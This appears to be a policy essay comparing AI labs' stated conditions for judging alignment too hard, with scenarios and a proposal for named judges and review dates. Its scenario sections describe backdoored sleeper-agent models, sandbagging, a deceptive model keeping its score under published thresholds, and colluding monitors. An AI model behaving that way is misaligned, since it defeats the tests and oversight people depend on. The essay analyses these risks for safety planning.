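| Shah and colleagues, for Google DeepMind (2025) | A large, general jump in capability, or a new paradigm | For a jump, roughly from chance to above 90% on a task in one round of scaling | Not stated | When staff test the new model | For a new paradigm, "fundamentally reconsider"; for a jump, nothing |
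| OpenAI, plan of 2022 | Models are too dangerous before they can help, or progress is discontinuous | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, Superalignment post (2023) | Nobody has a convincing solution | Less than "a very high level of confidence" | The machine learning and safety community | Mid-2027 | "Plan appropriately" |
| OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) | Progress unfolds differently from what OpenAI expected | Not stated | Not stated | As more capable systems appear | Possibly a change of approach |
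| Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* (2026) | Confidence in alignment and monitoring falls behind scaling | Not stated | OpenAI now; later perhaps auditors, governments or international bodies | Already visible | Withhold further scaling "as needed" |
| Alignment Research Center (2026) | Its way of explaining networks proves too expensive | When explaining scales worse than training | The Center | Quite possibly between February and August 2027 | Give up the method |
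| Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2025) | How much people will do about the risk | Five levels of political will | Whoever uses the plans | At any time | Work on the plan that fits |
| MIRI, update of 2024 | Alignment research is too slow and the public is listening | When policy looks better than research | MIRI's leaders | Before MIRI published the update | Policy first, and a call for a halt |

### The closest calls

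The table includes the 90% in Google DeepMind's row because a reader could check a new model against it, which nobody can do with a word like "large". Shah and colleagues never present it as a trigger. They write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether a harm counts as severe. That decision wouldn't settle whether capability has jumped, so the row lists no judge.

Anthropic's row could have used a different condition, because Anthropic also wrote that we should assume by default that we may be in a pessimistic scenario. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, treats this as a commitment about Anthropic's own conduct. On that reading, the condition has been met since Anthropic published the essay. The wording gives this reading some support, but Anthropic defends training large models in the same essay, so it plainly thought it could make this assumption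 and continue training them. The table therefore uses the failure of safety techniques, which could at least happen on a particular day.

OpenAI wrote in its 2022 plan that alignment could be so difficult that all of humanity would have to work on it together. For that reason, it committed to sharing its alignment research openly when this was safe. This commitment applied from the outset and did not depend on evidence that alignment is very hard.

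Pachocki's row was the hardest to fill in. Besides the loss of monitoring, he worries that alignment may not progress sufficiently faster than general intelligence. Comparing the two speeds would make a good condition if somebody could measure both, but he suggests no measure for either.

Redwood's and MIRI's rows are mostly about what people will do, so they reveal little about how hard alignment is.

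### Clear conditions with vague actions

The documents with the most specific conditions promise the least. OpenAI's Superalignment post sets a date and calls for an outside judge, but commits only to "plan appropriately". The Alignment Research Center sets a date and a standard, and says it will drop one research method if it fails. Anthropic, Pachocki and MIRI describe more drastic actions, such as a general halt or holding back scaling, but none of them gives a threshold that an outsider could check.

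Google DeepMind's paper has the same pattern within a single row, which gives a figure but no action for the jump, and an action but no figure for the new paradigm. OpenAI's 2022 and 2025 posts are vague about both the evidence and the response. Greenblatt is fairly clear about both, but his plans are advice and don't commit any company to following them.

Organisations may avoid pairing a precise condition with a drastic action because they don't want to be bound by it. A more charitable explanation is that the things people can measure soon and precisely tend to be narrow, and a narrow result justifies only a narrow response. For example, it would be odd for the Alignment Research Center to demand a worldwide halt because it couldn't explain a tiny network.

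Companies do state both the evidence that would trigger a response and the response itself when the stakes are smaller or a safeguard seems achievable, as in their frontier safety policies and OpenAI's monitoring rules. Nine documents are too few to choose between the two explanations, and both could be true.

### Models that pass every test

We can test these answers by imagining different futures and assuming in each that every organisation does exactly what it wrote and nothing more.

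In one such future, every new model over several years behaves impeccably in testing, and developers discover the problem only when a model is powerful enough to act against them. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment by Evan Hubinger and others that produced something like this on a small scale. The researchers trained coding models to insert security holes only when the year in the prompt was 2024. After the standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless, the models still inserted the holes when the year was 2024, but a tester who used only prompts with the year 2023 would have approved them.

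Anthropic's condition wouldn't be met until it was too late, because nobody would see a technique fail. At Google DeepMind, a red team that found nothing would have produced some evidence of safety. The company would notice that its models had become capable of severe harm, unless they were sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on tests). Once it noticed, it would have to rely on supervision, which would look sound because no problems had been found.

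OpenAI's 2022 plan would go wrong differently, because the models would seem fit to help with alignment research. OpenAI had warned that using AI to evaluate AI could amplify even subtle flaws in the assistant. In 2025 it added that it was wary of assuming "alignment by default", and that lessons from earlier models were useful but not definitive. That caution would be right in such a world, but nothing that happened there would prompt OpenAI to act on it.

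The two conditions about missing confidence are better because they can be met without a failure. In mid-2027 the research community might decide that a clean record isn't convincing, and OpenAI's condition would then be met even though no model had misbehaved. Pachocki's could be met just as early, since monitoring can weaken while behaviour looks fine. But neither document makes clear when OpenAI would have to stop.

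In this scenario, the Alignment Research Center's deadline would pass and reveal little either way. MIRI wants a halt before any warning comes, but it would be asking governments to stop an industry with a clean safety record. None of the documents would lead to someone seeing a warning sign and taking a promised action in time.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay that doesn't represent the views of OpenAI or Harvard, argues that we should get some warning. Present models fail in ways related to the task they were given. They cheat on it, or pursue it so eagerly that they break obvious rules, but they don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing something else. The author calls this "bounded misalignment" and thinks it lets developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

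Three monitors that each catch 60% of bad actions will together catch about 94% if their misses are independent. If they all collude with the model, they catch nothing, however many there are. Like Anthropic's employees, the author also hopes that developers can catch early, clumsy attempts at scheming by monitoring models throughout training.

This is a decent reason to think that the world of clean tests is unlikely, but a weaker reason to leave that world out of a plan. The author concedes that scheming could emerge with higher capabilities and that tests for it will get harder.

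### A new fault in every model

If each model showed a new kind of misalignment and its developer patched it within months, no document's condition would be met, and all the organisations would carry on. Anthropic would see techniques that work after some effort, as it expected in an intermediate scenario. OpenAI would see iterative deployment working as intended, and Google DeepMind's assumption about gradual progress would still hold.

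Constant repair is hard work, but it does not necessarily mean that alignment will fail. The outcome depends on the trend across successive models. The *Windows on Theory* essay treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously as AI helps to build its successors. The rate of change is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so misalignment will either grow or shrink. The essay is optimistic that it will shrink with enough investment.

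The time each repair takes might show the direction, but a count of faults or a record of whether developers fixed them would not. For example, a company might release a model every six months and need three months to patch the first one.

| Model | Months to patch, if each takes 25% longer than the last | Months to patch, if each takes 25% less |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 3.8 | 2.3 |
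| Third | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Fifth | 7.3 | 0.9 |

In both columns the company can truthfully report five faults, all patched within months, but in the left column the fifth fault is still open when the sixth model comes out. From then on the company falls further behind with every release. Anyone tracking repair times would have seen the trend by the third model, at least a year earlier. None of the nine documents includes such a measure.

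A patch can also be worse than it looks. Shah and colleagues recall a 2018 conference where many researchers presented ways to defend image classifiers, the programs that label pictures, against inputs designed to fool them. Seven of the defences relied on much the same trick, and within a few months other researchers had completely broken six of them and partly broken the seventh.

Pachocki describes how a successful fix might stop working. Developers can get a model to think in a generally aligned way, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort that thinking to permit whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent hacking incidents involving another company's model. If old faults return in a form that testers don't recognise, this scenario gradually becomes the one in which no test finds a problem.

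### A training run that skips steps

The easiest scenario to notice is a single training run that delivers far more than anyone expected. Suppose a developer expects each fourfold increase in computing power to bring one step in capability, which is about a step a year at the pace Shah and colleagues cite. A new training method then produces a model three steps ahead of schedule. The old method would have needed 64 times the computing power and three more years to produce it.

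Google DeepMind's condition would probably hold within days of the first tests, if the gains were general and the model had gone from hopeless to reliable at important tasks. What happens next depends on how far ahead the company has prepared, which Shah and colleagues describe only as "several" rounds of scaling. The company may already have protections for a model that arrives three rounds early if "several" means five, but it won't have them if "several" means two.

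Google DeepMind's promise to reconsider its whole approach covers only a new paradigm, and Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training method could fall within the present one. Google DeepMind could therefore have a model it had not prepared for and correctly say that the promise didn't apply because the paradigm hadn't changed.

OpenAI's 2022 condition would be met at the same moment, but its 2025 post would commit it to little more than keeping an open mind. Pachocki writes that large training runs are fundamentally experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, so "as needed" can't simply mean whenever a result is surprising. Even if OpenAI did withhold further scaling, it would already have the model. OpenAI's four-year deadline and the Alignment Research Center's window would stay the same, even though the time they were meant to allow would just have shrunk.

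Anthropic's condition would take longer to apply, because the company's techniques would first have to fail on the new model. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that the computing power behind the biggest models would grow about 1,000-fold over five years, compared with roughly 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that this might produce human-level performance on most tasks.

A company might also not notice some of the jump until customers had the model, since Shah and colleagues expect users to find abilities that its own staff miss.

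### The case for vague conditions

Organisations have good reasons for not writing sharper conditions, and the best is that they might choose the wrong measure. Anthropic recalls that in 2019 it seemed possible that AI would get stuck on logical reasoning, or on handling images as well as text. Models had overcome both obstacles by 2023, and Anthropic still saw no imminent concern in the systems then available. A company that had promised in 2019 to halt when this happened would have halted unnecessarily. Anthropic also notes that theorists long expected neural networks to get stuck on poor solutions during training, which mostly didn't happen, and that almost nobody foresaw how easily small changes to an input could fool them.

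This may get worse because, according to Pachocki, current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A condition needs a measurement, so organisations will tend to write conditions about the abilities that improve fastest rather than those that matter most.

Shah and colleagues argue that early precautions rest on thin evidence and can do more harm than good, and that giving up the benefits of AGI would also require significant evidence. The *Windows on Theory* essay adds that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted users makes misuse harder but also concentrates power among them.

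People can also game a published condition. A company under pressure may train its models to do well on the test that would otherwise have stopped it. A deceptive model could game the condition even more simply, by keeping its score below the published threshold.

Shah and colleagues write that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much. Anthropic gave largely the same reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

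These arguments are serious, but they don't justify as much vagueness as the table shows. The danger of choosing the wrong measure is a reason to revise conditions often. Shah and colleagues themselves reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. Their example is the Manhattan Project, where scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. Gaming is a reason to keep the exact test private, or to change it, while publishing what it tests for. The *Windows on Theory* essay, which raises concerns about heavy-handed rules, calls for restrictions tailored to specific, measurable risks, which is an argument for precision.

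The argument about rivals applies to what a company promises to do, but hardly at all to the condition that would trigger the promise. A company that stops training may fall behind its rivals, but it would lose much less by only announcing that the condition had been met. Leike made a promise of this kind when he said his team would tell the public if it missed its goal.

Vagueness also leads to disputes later, because people remember different promises. *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capability, then released models that did, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Whether or not that is fair, a dated, published statement would have made the dispute much shorter.

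### A named judge and a review date

An organisation could set a condition without fixing a number. It could state in ordinary words what would show that alignment is very hard, name the people who will decide whether that has happened, and set a date by which they must publish their answer. They could choose their measures at the time, using the best evidence available, as long as they explained the choice. This deals with most of the worry about choosing the wrong measures, and makes them harder for a company or a model to game.

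Reviews on fixed dates may come too late if progress speeds up. A better schedule, based on Google DeepMind's practice of measuring progress by inputs, is to hold a review each time the computing power used for training doubles. That would mean a review every six months if computing power grows fourfold a year, or every 3.6 months at the tenfold annual growth that Anthropic reports for an earlier period. A surprising result, such as a run that skips steps, should bring the next review forward.

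The judges would need to be able to say they can't tell, and the organisation would have to treat that answer as bad news. No other part of the scheme helps when every test comes back clean, because the judges would see the same reassuring results as everyone else. This requirement follows from Pachocki's principle that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling.

The scheme has weaknesses. Judges see only what a company shows them, and they may grow fond of the people who appoint them. A company could also carry on despite their finding, but it would have to do so in public. If several companies accepted the same judges, a bad finding would put pressure on all of them at once, which partly answers the objection about rivals.

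OpenAI's Superalignment post came closest to this, but OpenAI didn't name its judges.
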